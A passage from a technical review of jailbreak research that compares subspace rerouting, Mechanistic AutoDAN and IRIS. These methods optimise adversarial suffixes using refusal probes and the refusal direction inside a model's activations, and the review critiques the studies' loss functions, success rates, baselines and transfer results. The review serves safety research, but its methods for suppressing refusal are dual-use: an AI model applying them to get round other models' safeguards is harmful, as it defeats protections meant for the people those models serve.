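Different fluency rules explain another part of the conflict between Boreiko and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. Boreiko and colleagues only check whether a prompt meets a fluency threshold, so an adapted PRS suffix that barely passes counts as much as a well-written paragraph. Wang and colleagues compare attacks by how stealthy they are as well as how often they succeed, which gives readable prompts an advantage.

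The studies also ask different questions about compute. Wang and colleagues fit their results with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Its simplest form is

S(C) = A × (1 − e^(−C/c))

where S is the success at compute C, A the ceiling that the attack approaches, and c the compute at which it has covered 63% of the distance. Suppose one attack has a ceiling of 60% and c = 1, and another has a ceiling of 90% and c = 10. At C = 1 the first leads by 38% to 9%. At C = 20 the second leads by 78% to 60%. The first attack is more efficient and the second is stronger, and a study's budget decides which of them it will recommend. The budgets here really are that far apart. A median run of PRS on Llama 2 7B took about 85 times as much compute as GCG needed to reach the halfway mark on Qwen2.5 7B in the study by Ehghaghi and colleagues.

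## Gradient search against refusal probes: subspace rerouting

In March 2025, Winninger and colleagues introduced subspace rerouting, which proposes token swaps the way GCG does but scores them only by the model's activations, not by how likely they make an affirmative opening. The search tries to move those activations out of the region they occupy before a refusal and into the region they occupy before an ordinary answer.

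### A region to aim for instead of a phrase

The general loss adds up how far the activations are from where the search wants them:

L(s) = α₁ d(e₁, E₁) + α₂ d(e₂, E₂) + … + αₖ d(eₖ, Eₖ)

Here s is the suffix, the e's are the activations at the targeted layers, the E's are the target regions at those layers, d measures the distance from each region, and the α's weight the layers. The search follows the gradient of this sum back to the suffix tokens, as GCG does with the gradient of its target phrase. It can only use activations from positions after the start of the suffix, because a token can't affect the tokens before it. Winninger and colleagues tried three ways of defining the region.

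The probe version trains a linear probe at each targeted layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The training set had 60 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one that differed by a few words, so that a request to break into a database became a request to secure it. If p is a probe's probability that the prompt is harmful, the loss is

−α₁ log(1 − p₁) − α₂ log(1 − p₂) − … − αₖ log(1 − pₖ)

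which approaches zero when every probe calls the prompt harmless.

The refusal-direction version sets a target for the activation's projection onto the refusal direction and penalises the squared difference between the projection and the target. If the original request's projection is q, the target is (1 + a)q. Setting a to −1 makes the target zero, which removes the refusal component, and setting it to −2 makes the target −q, which reverses it. Another term was meant to keep the rest of the activation unchanged, but it made little difference.

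The two losses behave differently even when the harmless side is the same for both. In the two-dimensional Python example, the original wording projected to 3.4 and the halfway point was 1.5. With a = −2, the target is −3.4. The rewording "Which command stops a Python process?" projects to −0.6, well on the harmless side. A probe that outputs σ(projection − 1.5) gives it a loss of about 0.12, so the search is nearly finished. The squared gap is still 2.8², or about 7.8. A rewording at −6.2 would have the same squared gap, although it lies much deeper in the harmless region.

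The attention version works on individual attention heads. Arditi and colleagues had seen a successful suffix shift several heads' attention away from the instruction, so Winninger and colleagues tried rewarding that shift directly. They got slightly better results by shrinking the output of the four heads that contributed most to refusal, and they reported those results.

### Results on four small models

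The researchers tested four chat models from 2024, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions. They filtered out plain refusals with a word list, scored the remaining replies with a language model, and checked doubtful cases by hand. The baseline was nanoGCG, an open-source version of GCG with several later improvements.

| Model | Probes | Refusal direction | Attention heads | nanoGCG | No attack |
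|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 94% | 85% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 34% | 53% | 0% |

Some of these figures overstate how often a single attempt works. The attention results count a request as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. nanoGCG's 53% on Gemma likewise allows ten attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 20% of the time. The Qwen row is weak evidence for any method, because targeting randomly chosen heads in the model's last layers worked about as well as targeting the heads involved in refusal.

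The evidence for internal signals therefore comes mainly from the two Llama models, where nanoGCG almost always failed and the probe version usually succeeded. In the companion blog post *Subspace Rerouting*, Winninger describes a GCG run in which Gemma 2 2B, after an hour and a half of optimisation, began its reply with the target phrase and then refused anyway. Boreiko and colleagues saw Gemma 7B do the same under random search. A search that scores activations can't meet its objective just by eliciting a target phrase, which may partly explain why the probe version did better.

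However, a suffix can satisfy the probe objective by changing the subject of the request. Llama answered nearly all requests about bombs with cake recipes that promised an "explosion" of flavours, and other replies defined Python classes with explosive names. Winninger and colleagues attribute this drift to the probes' training requests, which leaned heavily towards hacking. But the objective itself also rewards drift, because a probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones gives its best score to a prompt that has become harmless. GCG is partly protected because its target phrase restates the request. Drift was most common when the added text was long or came before the request. It also makes the success rate depend more on whether the judge notices that a willing, detailed reply answers a different question.

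The same tendency appears in the readable suffixes. About 30% of the five-token suffixes that the refusal-direction version found for Llama 3.2 1B formed something like a phrase, which is unusual for a gradient search. Several were requests for a lawful or responsible treatment of the subject, and some of the replies were harmless as a result. The researchers judged readability by eye, without measuring perplexity. They also did not run GCG with equally short suffixes, so the readability may come from the length and not from the internal objective. In the blog post, Winninger finds suffixes of even six tokens hard to interpret.

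The prompts rarely transferred to other models. Six of the twelve possible transfers between the four models produced no successes. The highest success rate was 33%, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen, which complied with 12% of the requests without an attack. Winninger and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to how closely the method fits a suffix to one model's activations.

The gap between the probe and refusal-direction versions is harder to explain. The trained probes nearly coincided with the refusal direction, so both versions treat almost the same activations as harmless, yet one succeeded twice as often as the other on Llama 3.2 3B. Winninger and colleagues suspect that they chose a poor loss, and the Python example suggests a possible flaw in it. The probe loss pushes the activation across a boundary, while the refusal-direction loss pushes it toward a particular value at several layers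 at once. A search that can only swap whole tokens will rarely hit such values, and it may discard a good prompt for overshooting them. Running the refusal-direction version with a loss that stops pushing once the activation crosses the boundary would test this explanation.

### Aiming at one, two or three layers

Layers after the last targeted one don't affect the loss, so the search can skip them both when it scores a candidate and when it computes a gradient. If the last targeted layer is a third of the way through the model, each evaluation takes about a third of the usual computation.

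Whether a prompt found so cheaply will work is another matter. Winninger and colleagues attacked Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, with only three added tokens and varied the layers whose probes they targeted:

| Targeted layers | Success | Probe readings on the way up |
|---|---|---|
| One early layer | 0% | Harmless at the target, harmful again soon afterwards |
| An early and a late layer | 54% | About 0.6 harmless between the targets in successes, back to harmful in failures |
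| An early, a middle and a late layer | 100% | Close to 1.0 harmless from the first target to the output |

The late target was layer 14, so the runs that worked every time could skip at most an eighth of the model. Targeting only the early layer would have skipped about two thirds, but it never worked. Elsewhere, the paper reports successful attacks that ran only a third of this model and took 14 seconds. The three-token limit may explain the difference, since a longer suffix can do more to change what happens in the later layers.

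Winninger and colleagues say the model can "recover" from an early shift. They found that refusal directions from different layers are nearly parallel in roughly the last third of the model but vary before that. They interpret this to mean that an early shift acts on a representation of harm that is still changing, so later layers can undo it. The middle target helps because early targets are the quickest to reach, and a prompt that has reached one starts closer to the next.

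The recovery may not involve any active correction, though. The suffix comes after the request, so it doesn't change the activations at the request's tokens. Later layers can read the harmful content from those tokens again, even after the suffix has made the final token look harmless at layer 5. The experiment also changed the number of targets and their depth at once. Without a run that targeted only the middle or only the late layer, it can't show whether three targets were necessary or one well-placed target would have been enough.

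### Can a prompt do what a direct edit does?

Activation steering means editing a model's activations while it runs. A user who can only type can't do that, so it matters whether a prompt can have the same effect. Winninger and colleagues compared steering with adversarial suffixes on Llama 3.2 1B, using 60 harmful requests. They recorded activations for the bare requests, the requests with random suffixes, the requests with suffixes from the refusal-direction version, and the bare requests with direct edits at the same four layers that the suffixes targeted.

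The edited activations drifted back towards refusal between edits, while those produced by the optimised suffixes stayed on the harmless side throughout the layers, including layers the search had not targeted. In the later layers, the overall distribution of activations under the optimised suffixes also stayed closer to that of the bare requests than the distribution of edited activations did, and it looked much like the distribution under random suffixes. Winninger and colleagues conclude that direct edits create activations the model would never produce on its own, and that later layers then pull them back.

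The comparison favours the suffixes in two ways. According to the paper's formula, the search targeted a projection of −2 times the original value, while the edit targeted −1 times that value. In the blog post, Winninger calls this "slight cheating". The suffix run also included only successful suffixes. If prompts fail when their activations revert, excluding the failures removes most of the prompts whose activations revert.

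In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe another kind of recovery, which happens over the course of a reply rather than from layer to layer. While they steered Llama 3.3 70B off the subject, it explicitly corrected itself and returned to the question in 3.8% of cases. Smaller models did so less often.

Winninger's guess that no input can produce the edited activations has since received a proof, at least for exact matches. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, start from the fact that a model with a limited context accepts only finitely many prompts. Those prompts produce a finite set of points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of the points would have to land exactly on another. To show that this practically never happens, they write the squared distance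 between the steered activation and the other prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights:

g(Θ) = ‖e′(Θ) − (e(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

Here e is the activation being steered, v is the steering vector and e′ is the activation from the other prompt. For common model designs, g is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. It is therefore either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one choice of weights for which g isn't zero. Since v is a function of the weights, the argument covers vectors computed as a difference of averages, including the refusal direction. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

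The theorem is a limited obstacle to probe-guided prompt search, which only has to reach the right side of a boundary, or half the space, rather than a specific point. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered activation, but their experiments show that a jailbreak doesn't need to come close. They put up to 64 examples of compliance in front of a harmful request to Llama 3.2 1B. With 32 or more, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Steering can also succeed where a text attack fails. A version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist changes to its activations withstood a simple text attack on all 572 requests, while steering succeeded on 91%. How easily researchers can steer a model is therefore a poor guide to whether a user can jailbreak it with a prompt.

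Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, measured how close a prompt can get in practice. Akar adds a steering vector to the tokens that the chat format places between the user's text and the reply, and records the resulting activations t at four layers. The search then looks for a suffix that produces the same activations without the vector, by minimising

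L(s) = Σ ‖e(s) − t‖²

summed over those layers and tokens. One vector made the model answer in German, and another, the refusal direction with its sign reversed, was meant to stop it refusing.

On Gemma 2 2B, adding the vector for German directly produced German replies to 90% of English prompts, and the optimised suffixes did so for 87%. Akar also calculated a vector from the changes that the suffixes had caused, and adding it to the activations produced German replies to 80%. Limiting suffixes to discrete tokens still made them less effective. With a weaker vector as the target, ordinary suffixes reached 53%, while suffixes made of arbitrary vectors that correspond to no word reached 97%.

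Refusal was much harder to reproduce. The direct edit made Gemma 2 2B comply with only 11 of 22 harmful requests, and the suffixes with 6. The distance to the target fell about as far as it had for German, so poor matching doesn't explain the gap. With the suffixes, 20 of the 22 replies contained no stock refusal phrase, but HarmBench's classifier counted only 6 as compliance. Akar suggests that the vector has more to do with avoiding refusal phrases than with complying. German may also be an easy case because an ordinary prompt for it already exists (a request to answer in German), and nothing similar exists for refusal.

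Akar also reran the refusal-direction version of subspace rerouting, using the loss from its published code. No reply contained a refusal phrase, but only 1 of 22 counted as compliance. Reading the activations at all the tokens between prompt and reply, instead of only the last, raised the count to 5, compared with 6 for Akar's own loss. The choice of position mattered more than the form of the loss, so reading only the last token may also have limited the refusal-direction version.

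### How much the new objective is worth

Subspace rerouting was far faster than GCG on the models Winninger and colleagues tested. On Llama 3.2 1B, an attempt took about 18 seconds with the probe version and 94 minutes with nanoGCG, roughly 300 times as long. On Gemma 2 2B, nanoGCG took about 14 times as long. One of the paper's tables makes the gap look 60 times larger, apparently because it lists nanoGCG's seconds as minutes. Training the probes took another 15 minutes on average, which adds 15 seconds per request if the attacker has 60 requests.

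Skipping layers can't explain a 300-fold speedup, since even stopping a third of the way up the model only saves a factor of three. Most of the speedup must come from taking fewer steps and doing less computation per step. NanoGCG optimised much longer suffixes and has to process the target phrase for every candidate. Nobody has tested how much faster NanoGCG would have been with shorter suffixes and a rule for stopping early.

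The probe loss is also better for finding promising prompts than for ranking them. In one 16-second run, the search collected 160 candidates for a single request, and 92 of them worked. The candidate with the lowest loss failed, and the one the judge rated highest had a clearly higher loss. An attacker who tries several candidates will therefore do much better than one who submits only the candidate with the lowest loss, and a fair comparison with black-box search would allow the same number of attempts for both methods.

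A larger doubt concerns the baseline, because GCG is the only rival attack in the paper. Boreiko and colleagues attacked three of the models that Winninger and colleagues used, and their unfiltered results allow a rough comparison:

| Model | Probe version | PRS (Boreiko) | nanoGCG, one try | GCG (Boreiko) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 95% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 94% | 0% | 24% |
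| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 94% | 20% | 32% |

PRS, which needs only score access, does better than the probe version on all three. The comparison is only indicative, because almost everything else differed. Winninger and colleagues used a selection of AdvBench requests and a general language model as judge, while Boreiko and colleagues took both the requests and the judge from HarmBench. PRS also had to overcome Llama 2's safety instructions, while Winninger and colleagues told the Llama models only to be helpful assistants and gave Gemma no instructions. But PRS was helped by its template and repeated verdicts. The choice of judge may matter most. When Akar used HarmBench's classifier to score the outputs published with subspace rerouting, the success rates were substantially lower than the paper's.

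The two GCG columns suggest that the baseline was weak on at least one model. NanoGCG failed in all 24 attempts on Llama 3.2 3B. If its true success rate had been the 24% that Boreiko and colleagues measured, 24 straight failures would occur about once in 700 times. Some of GCG's weakness can also be fixed without using the model's internal representations. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) raised GCG's success on the model under attack from 43.7% to 78.7% by changing only which suffixes survive from one stage of the search to the next, so that several lines of search continue instead of one. Subspace rerouting also keeps a pool of candidates and moves to another when progress stalls. NanoGCG handles its pool differently, so the objective was not quite the only difference between the two methods.

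Akar's experiments come closer to isolating the objective. They use the same nanoGCG search, starting suffix, length, number of steps and judge, and replace only the loss. For German, matching activations beat aiming for a German opening phrase by 87% to 37% on Gemma 2 2B and by 97% to 83% on Qwen3 1.7B, though Akar tried only one such phrase. For harmful requests the results were mixed:

| Model | GCG's target phrase | Matching steered activations |
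|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11 of 22 | 9 of 22 |

Across both models, the target phrase produced 14 successes and the activations 15, so the internal objective had no clear advantage. Doubling the number of steps raised the activation results to 7 and 12, but Akar doesn't report the same extension for GCG. Akar also didn't test the probe version, which had been by far the more successful one on the Llama models. The evidence for its advantage over GCG still comes only from the original experiments, which used models of at most 3 billion parameters. Winninger ran them on a personal computer and warns in the blog post that the approach may not work on larger models.

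## Replacing the output score with a probe in a genetic search: Mechanistic AutoDAN

Akar changed the loss in a gradient search. In May 2026, Collu and colleagues made the same kind of change to AutoDAN's genetic search, which uses no gradients. They ran it with its usual score, the probability of an affirmative opening, and then with a probe's prediction of refusal, read partway through the forward pass (the model's run through its layers on a given text). They call the second version Mechanistic AutoDAN. The comparison is the cleanest published test of an internal score against an output score, because both versions use the same starting template, method of making candidates, requests and judge. Collu and colleagues also ran the search with the probe's score reversed, and that control changes how to interpret most of their other results.

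### One changed step in the loop

| Step in each round | AutoDAN | Mechanistic AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Make new candidates | Recombining, rewording, synonyms | The same |
| Score every candidate | The whole model reads the prompt and the target phrase | The first few layers read the prompt, and a probe rates it |
| Choose parents and favoured words | By score | By score |
| Test a prompt | The whole model writes a reply, and a judge rates it | The same |

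The probe saves work only in the second row. It predicts refusal but can't show that the model complied, so the search still needs full replies and verdicts.

Replacing the output score with a probe may also slightly change the third row. Liu and colleagues choose parents at random, giving a prompt with score S a probability proportional to e^S. A prompt that scores 0.2 higher than another is therefore about 1.2 times as likely to become a parent, and one that scores 3 higher is about 20 times as likely. Log-probabilities and a probe's raw outputs have different scales, so switching from one to the other can change how strongly selection favors high-scoring prompts, even when both rank the prompts identically.

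Collu and colleagues trained two probes at every layer, a linear one and a small neural network. They took about 3,600 harmful requests from five public lists, removed those that models don't actually refuse, and balanced the rest with harmless requests. A language model expanded the set to 10,000 prompts by writing harmless requests in the style of harmful ones and the reverse, so that style alone would not reveal the label. They kept similar sentences together when splitting the set, so that the test prompts were not near-copies of training prompts. The labels mostly record whether a request is of a kind that models refuse, and they don't show how the target responded to different wordings of one request, which is the information a search needs.

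### Success rates on three models

Each search had the same 100 requests. Where both probes ran at a similar depth, the table gives the range of their success rates.

| Score | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3Guard 4B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (template alone) | 34% | 4% | 0% |
| Affirmative opening (AutoDAN) | 100% | 87% | 89% |
| Probe at layer 1 | 96% | 93–96% | 28–32% |
| Probe at layer 2 | 99–100% | 91–92% | not tested |
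| Probe at layer 10 or 11 | 94–96% | 84–89% | 79–82% |
| Latest layer tested | 92–95% | 82–87% | 73–82% |

On the two smaller models, the earliest probes matched or beat AutoDAN and cut the time per round of search by about half, from 0.69 seconds to between 0.32 and 0.36 on Llama and from 0.80 to about 0.32 on Qwen3Guard. On the 27B model, a probe at layer 1 was clearly too early, but one at layer 10 came fairly close to AutoDAN.

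With 100 requests, two equally good searches will often differ by about five points. So the gap between 82% and 89% on the 27B model could be chance, as could much of the 96% that the best of eight probes reached on Qwen3Guard. For one of the layer-1 probes on Llama, the paper reports 96% in its main results and 99% in its appendix. The fall to about 30% on the 27B model is far too large to be chance.

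Both smaller targets are poorly suited to comparing scores. AutoDAN already succeeded on every request to Llama 3.2 3B, so no other score could do better. Boreiko and colleagues measured a success rate of at most 5% for AutoDAN on any of their Llama models, but they gave the models safety instructions and used a different judge. Qwen3Guard is an odd choice because it is a moderation model. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training it on 1.19 million examples to label text as safe, controversial or unsafe. It classifies requests rather than answering them, so its results are weak evidence about chat models of the same size.

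The judge, GPT-5-mini, saw replies of at most 100 tokens and counted an unfinished one as a success if it was heading towards harmful information. A model that began to comply but would have refused later in the reply would therefore count as jailbroken. Under those rules, the verdicts seem sound. A human annotator who didn't know the verdicts agreed with 98 of 100. Half of the 100 had been judged successes, so at most two of those 50 were false.

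### What layer 10 of 64 saves

A probe at layer 10 of a 64-layer model needs only 10/64 of the layers, or about 16%. AutoDAN's search took 17.4 seconds per round on the 27B model, so if all of that time went into running layers, the probe would reduce it to

17.4 × 10/64 ≈ 2.7 seconds

The measured time with the linear probe was 4.8 seconds. Part of the search time, such as the time spent making candidates, doesn't depend on depth. This fixed part can be roughly estimated from the layer-1 probe. One layer should take about 0.3 seconds, but the search took about 1.5, which leaves about 1.2 seconds for everything else. Adding that to the estimate for layer 10 raises it to about 3.9 seconds.

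Collu and colleagues report that probing at layer 10 cuts the time by 72% with the linear probe and 60% with the neural-network probe. The 60% figure is based on a time of 7.05 seconds, the same time they list for layer 29. This looks like a copying error, since their appendix gives 4.33 seconds for layer 10, a saving of 75%.

These percentages cover only the search part of a round. The appendix also reports how many rounds each request took and how long the whole attack lasted, including replies and verdicts. The last column below is the average time per request divided by the success rate, so it includes the time spent on failures.

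| Score on Qwen 3.6 27B | Search per round | Rounds | Time per request | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative opening | 17.4 s | 19.6 | 868 s | 975 s |
| Linear probe, layer 1 | 1.5 s | 42.0 | 1,176 s | 3,676 s |
| Linear probe, layer 10 | 4.8 s | 23.3 | 754 s | 920 s |
| Neural-network probe, layer 10 | 4.3 s | 24.4 | 770 s | 975 s |
| Linear probe, layer 32 | 8.2 s | 28.6 | 1,000 s | 1,370 s |
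| Neural-network probe, layer 29 | 7.1 s | 24.5 | 837 s | 1,020 s |

AutoDAN spent about 342 of its 868 seconds on search (19.6 × 17.4). A score that took no time to compute would have shortened the attack by only 39%, unless it also reduced the number of rounds. The linear probe at layer 10 needed more rounds than AutoDAN but shortened the attack by 13%. It saved about 6% of the time per success, while the neural-network probe at the same layer saved no time per success. The layer-1 probe took the least time per round but by far the most per success, because most of its searches failed after using up all their rounds.

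On Llama, search took only 0.69 of the 5.5 seconds in an average AutoDAN round. Every probe lengthened the average attack on that model, from 43 seconds to between 45 and 69. On Qwen3Guard, the layer-1 probes cut the average from 139 to about 85 seconds. Search accounted for less than 20 of those 139 seconds, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, including fewer rounds. The times vary so much between requests that their standard deviations are often as large as the averages. Collu and colleagues therefore present the probe as a comparable alternative to AutoDAN's score and don't claim that it makes the whole attack faster.

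### Choosing the prompts that the probe expects to fail

If the probe guides the search towards prompts that work, reversing its score should guide the search away from them. Collu and colleagues tested this by keeping the candidates that the probe scored as most likely to be refused.

| Probe | Llama, normal | Llama, reversed | Qwen3Guard, normal | Qwen3Guard, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 96% | 96% | 93% | 92% |
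| Neural network, layer 1 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 89% |
| Linear, layer 10 | 96% | 96% | – | – |
| Neural network, layer 11 | 94% | 96% | – | – |
| Linear, layer 14 (Llama) or 17 (Qwen3Guard) | 92% | 99% | 87% | 89% |
| Neural network, layer 14 or 17 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 89% |

Reversing the probe's score lowered the success rate in four of the ten pairs, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two. The average was 92.7% with the normal score and 93.1% with the reversed one. The searches therefore did not succeed because they favored prompts that the probe scored as likely to be answered.

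Collu and colleagues attribute most of the success to synonym replacement and the genetic procedure. Repeated testing would also help, because the search can stop at the first prompt that works. The averages in the appendix imply a limit of 50 rounds. If each round's prompt had an independent 10% chance of success, 50 rounds would produce at least one success 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Real attempts on one request are not independent, but the example shows how a search can succeed on nearly every request without any help from its score. Repeated testing also fits Beyer and colleagues' finding that AutoDAN's prompts barely improve during a run.

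A genetic search can fail when its score is useless. *GlobalPuzzle* (2026) describes a genetic search that reassembles eroded jigsaw puzzles. Replacing its learned score with random numbers reduced the rate of perfect solutions on the smaller puzzles from 68.6% to 1.9%. Few arrangements of a jigsaw are correct, whereas many rewordings of a template seem to have worked on Llama and Qwen3Guard.

Reversing the score is an imperfect control because it could have two effects that cancel out. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests can give a good score to a prompt that has changed the subject, as happened in the experiments by Winninger and colleagues, while the reversed score favours prompts that keep the harmful subject. The normal score could thus reduce refusals but lose some successes because prompts drift off the subject, and the reversed score could do the opposite. Choosing parents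 at random would be a neutral comparison. *HypoEvolve* (2026), a genetic search for scientific hypotheses, made this comparison with everything else fixed, and score-based selection raised the average quality of the results on both measures. AutoDAN's own score needs the same test, since it may have contributed as little as the probe on the two smaller models.

Collu and colleagues did not run the reversed-score control on the 27B model, where they say the probe matters most. Their evidence there is that, with the same loop and edits, the search succeeded on about 30% of requests using a probe at layer 1 and about 80% using one at layer 10. The choice of score clearly affected the outcome, but a bad score can also do harm by discarding good prompts that random selection would have kept. The layer-10 probe would have added about 50 points if random selection reached 30% on this model, but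 only about 5 if it reached 75%. The claim that probes become more useful as models grow also relies on one large model, which differs from the smaller ones in more than size.

### Why an accurate probe can be a poor guide

Collu and colleagues first planned to place the probe wherever it classified held-out prompts best. That rule did not work well, as their linear probes show:

| Linear probe | Accuracy on held-out prompts | Attack success rate |
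|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, layer 1 | 89.0% | 93% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, layer 17 | 99.2% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, layer 1 | 88.2% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, layer 10 | 96.7% | 82% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, layer 32 | 99.5% | 73% |

From about layer 15 of the 27B model upwards, nearly every probe was between 98% and 99.7% accurate. With roughly 1,500 test prompts, one percentage point is about 15 prompts, so accuracy hardly distinguishes these layers. Low accuracy is a reason to avoid layer 1, but the equally inaccurate layer-1 probe on Qwen3Guard did not harm the search, presumably because the search there hardly depended on the score.

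Accuracy measures how well a probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In a search, every candidate contains the same request, so the probe has to rank different wordings of the prompt around it. Suppose a probe gives ten versions of the refused Python question refusal probabilities between 0.97 and 0.99. It has classified all ten correctly, but their order may be random. Conversely, adding a large constant to a probe's raw output would ruin its accuracy by making it classify every prompt as harmful, but wouldn't change the ranking or the odds of selection, which depend only on differences between scores. A better test of a layer would take many wordings of one request and check whether the probe gives lower refusal scores to those that the model answers more often.

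A probe may also detect harmfulness rather than refusal, and a jailbreak can suppress refusal while leaving the model's representation of harmfulness in place. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports this for some jailbreaks. The experiments in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* are consistent with this, as probes reached up to 99% accuracy on features that persisted even when the model complied. This persistence is useful to a defender but a problem for a search, because a probe that still detects harm in a working jailbreak will rate it no better than a failed one.

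Some probes mostly recognise wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of several models and tested them on unfamiliar datasets. At the first, middle and last layers of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 98% to nearly 100% on familiar data, but only 23%, 32% and 42% on AdvBench. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did about as well as the probes on familiar data. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. A synonym search could lower such a probe's score by replacing an alarming word, without bringing the model any closer to answering. The style-matched prompts that Collu and colleagues used should reduce this problem. But their training lists contain plain requests, while the search scores requests inside a long jailbreak template, so the reported accuracy is weak evidence of how well the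 probe ranks the search's prompts.

The model may also not use the information in the form the probe reads. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in models that process text, sound and images. In the main model, emotion was easiest to read at the last layer, but adding an emotion direction there changed the model's writing no more than adding a random one. Adding it at four earlier layers together had 26 times the effect of adding it at the last layer. Adding it at a single earlier layer had about seven times the effect, but that result was statistically uncertain. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports that, in speech models, the correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of editing that layer ranges from slightly negative to 0.64, so accuracy can help to choose a layer in some models but not in all. Both experiments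 edited activations, while Mechanistic AutoDAN only reads them, so they support the point by analogy.

Layer 1 of the 27B model may have failed for a related reason. A score from such an early layer could reward the kind of temporary change that Winninger and colleagues saw when they targeted a single early layer. Collu and colleagues can't say which layer would have been best, because renting hardware cost too much for them to test more than a few of the 64. They call their choice of layer 10 pragmatic.

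### Transfer to the other two models

Collu and colleagues also tested the prompts from each search on the two models not used in that search. The figures are success rates on the target model, again given as ranges where both probes ran.

| Found on → tried on | Template alone | AutoDAN | Layer 1 | Layer 10 or 11 | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B → Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 34% | 42–49% | 17–31% | 17–24% |
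| Llama 3B → Qwen 27B | 0% | 15% | 24–30% | 9–10% | 7–14% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B → Llama 3B | 34% | 61% | 41–48% | 76–81% | 55–74% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B → Qwen 27B | 0% | 15% | 10–19% | 36% | 20–38% |
| Qwen 27B → Llama 3B | 34% | 66% | 32–43% | 72–74% | 48–59% |
| Qwen 27B → Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 27% | 4–5% | 49–50% | 21–29% |

With either Qwen model as the source, the layer-10 probes beat AutoDAN on both targets while using less than a third of the source model's layers. With Llama as the source, the order reversed, and the layer-1 probes beat AutoDAN on both targets while the probes at layers 10 and 11 did worse. Success rates against Llama look high partly because the bare template already succeeded 34% of the time. Prompts from the linear layer-1 probe on the 27B model succeeded against Llama only 32% of the time, so that search did not improve on the template for this target.

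Collu and colleagues suggest that earlier and intermediate activations carry refusal features that are less specific to one model. The Llama results don't fit a simple version of that idea. Layer numbers aren't directly comparable across models, since layer 10 is 36% of the way up Llama, 28% of the way up Qwen3Guard and 16% of the way up the 27B model. But using relative depth doesn't resolve the conflict, because prompts from Llama's layer-2 probes, only 7% of the way up, also transferred worse than AutoDAN's.

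The transfer results suggest that the choice of probe mattered on Qwen3Guard, even though reversing the score did not change the success rate on that model. Prompts found with its layer-1 and layer-10 probes had similar success rates on Qwen3Guard, but on Llama the layer-1 prompts succeeded on 41–48% of requests and the layer-10 prompts on 76–81%, a gap too large to be chance. Part of this gap may come from the length of the search, because the layer-1 runs took fewer rounds on average and so made fewer edits to the template. Testing the reversed-score prompts on the other models would help separate the two explanations. If they transferred as well as the prompts from the normal layer-10 search, the advantage over AutoDAN would have to come from something other than the probe's ability to predict refusal.

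## Penalising the refusal direction to find prompts that transfer: IRIS

Winninger and colleagues replaced GCG's output score with an internal one, and Collu and colleagues did the same with AutoDAN's. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of score at once in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. They kept the usual reward for a chosen reply and added a penalty for activations that point along the refusal direction. They call this objective IRIS and combined it with both GCG and AutoDAN. Searching only on Llama 3 8B, they found single suffixes that worked on most requests to GPT-4o and several other commercial models. AutoDAN's handwritten template and the selection of the best of 50 suffixes contributed to that success.

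### A reward for the reply and a penalty for refusal

For a request q and a suffix s, the search minimises

L(s) = −(1 − β) log p(y | q, s) + β Σ (r̂·h)²

Here y is the target reply, r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and the h's are the activations at the prompt's last token in every layer. The weight β runs from 0, which leaves only the output term, to 1, which leaves only the penalty. Its value doesn't show how much each term contributes, because one term is a log-probability and the other is a sum of squared projections over many layers.

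The refused Python question shows how the two terms combine. With a single layer, β = 0.5 and the same invented numbers as before, the four wordings score as follows:

| Wording | Output term, −log p("Sure") | Penalty, projection² | IRIS loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | 3.91 | 11.56 | 7.74 |
| Could you help me kill a Python process? | 0.92 | 6.76 | 3.84 |
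| Could you help me stop a Python process? | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Which command stops a Python process? | 3.00 | 0.36 | 1.68 |

"Could you help me stop a Python process?" ranks first because it scores well on both terms. "Could you help me kill a Python process?" ranks second by the probability of "Sure" alone, but the penalty moves it to third. Because the penalty is squared, it is smallest at a projection of zero. It is the same for 0.6 and −0.6, and would be larger for an average harmless prompt, at −1.0. IRIS is meant to remove the refusal component, as subspace rerouting does when its target is zero, and does not push the activation further towards the harmless prompts.

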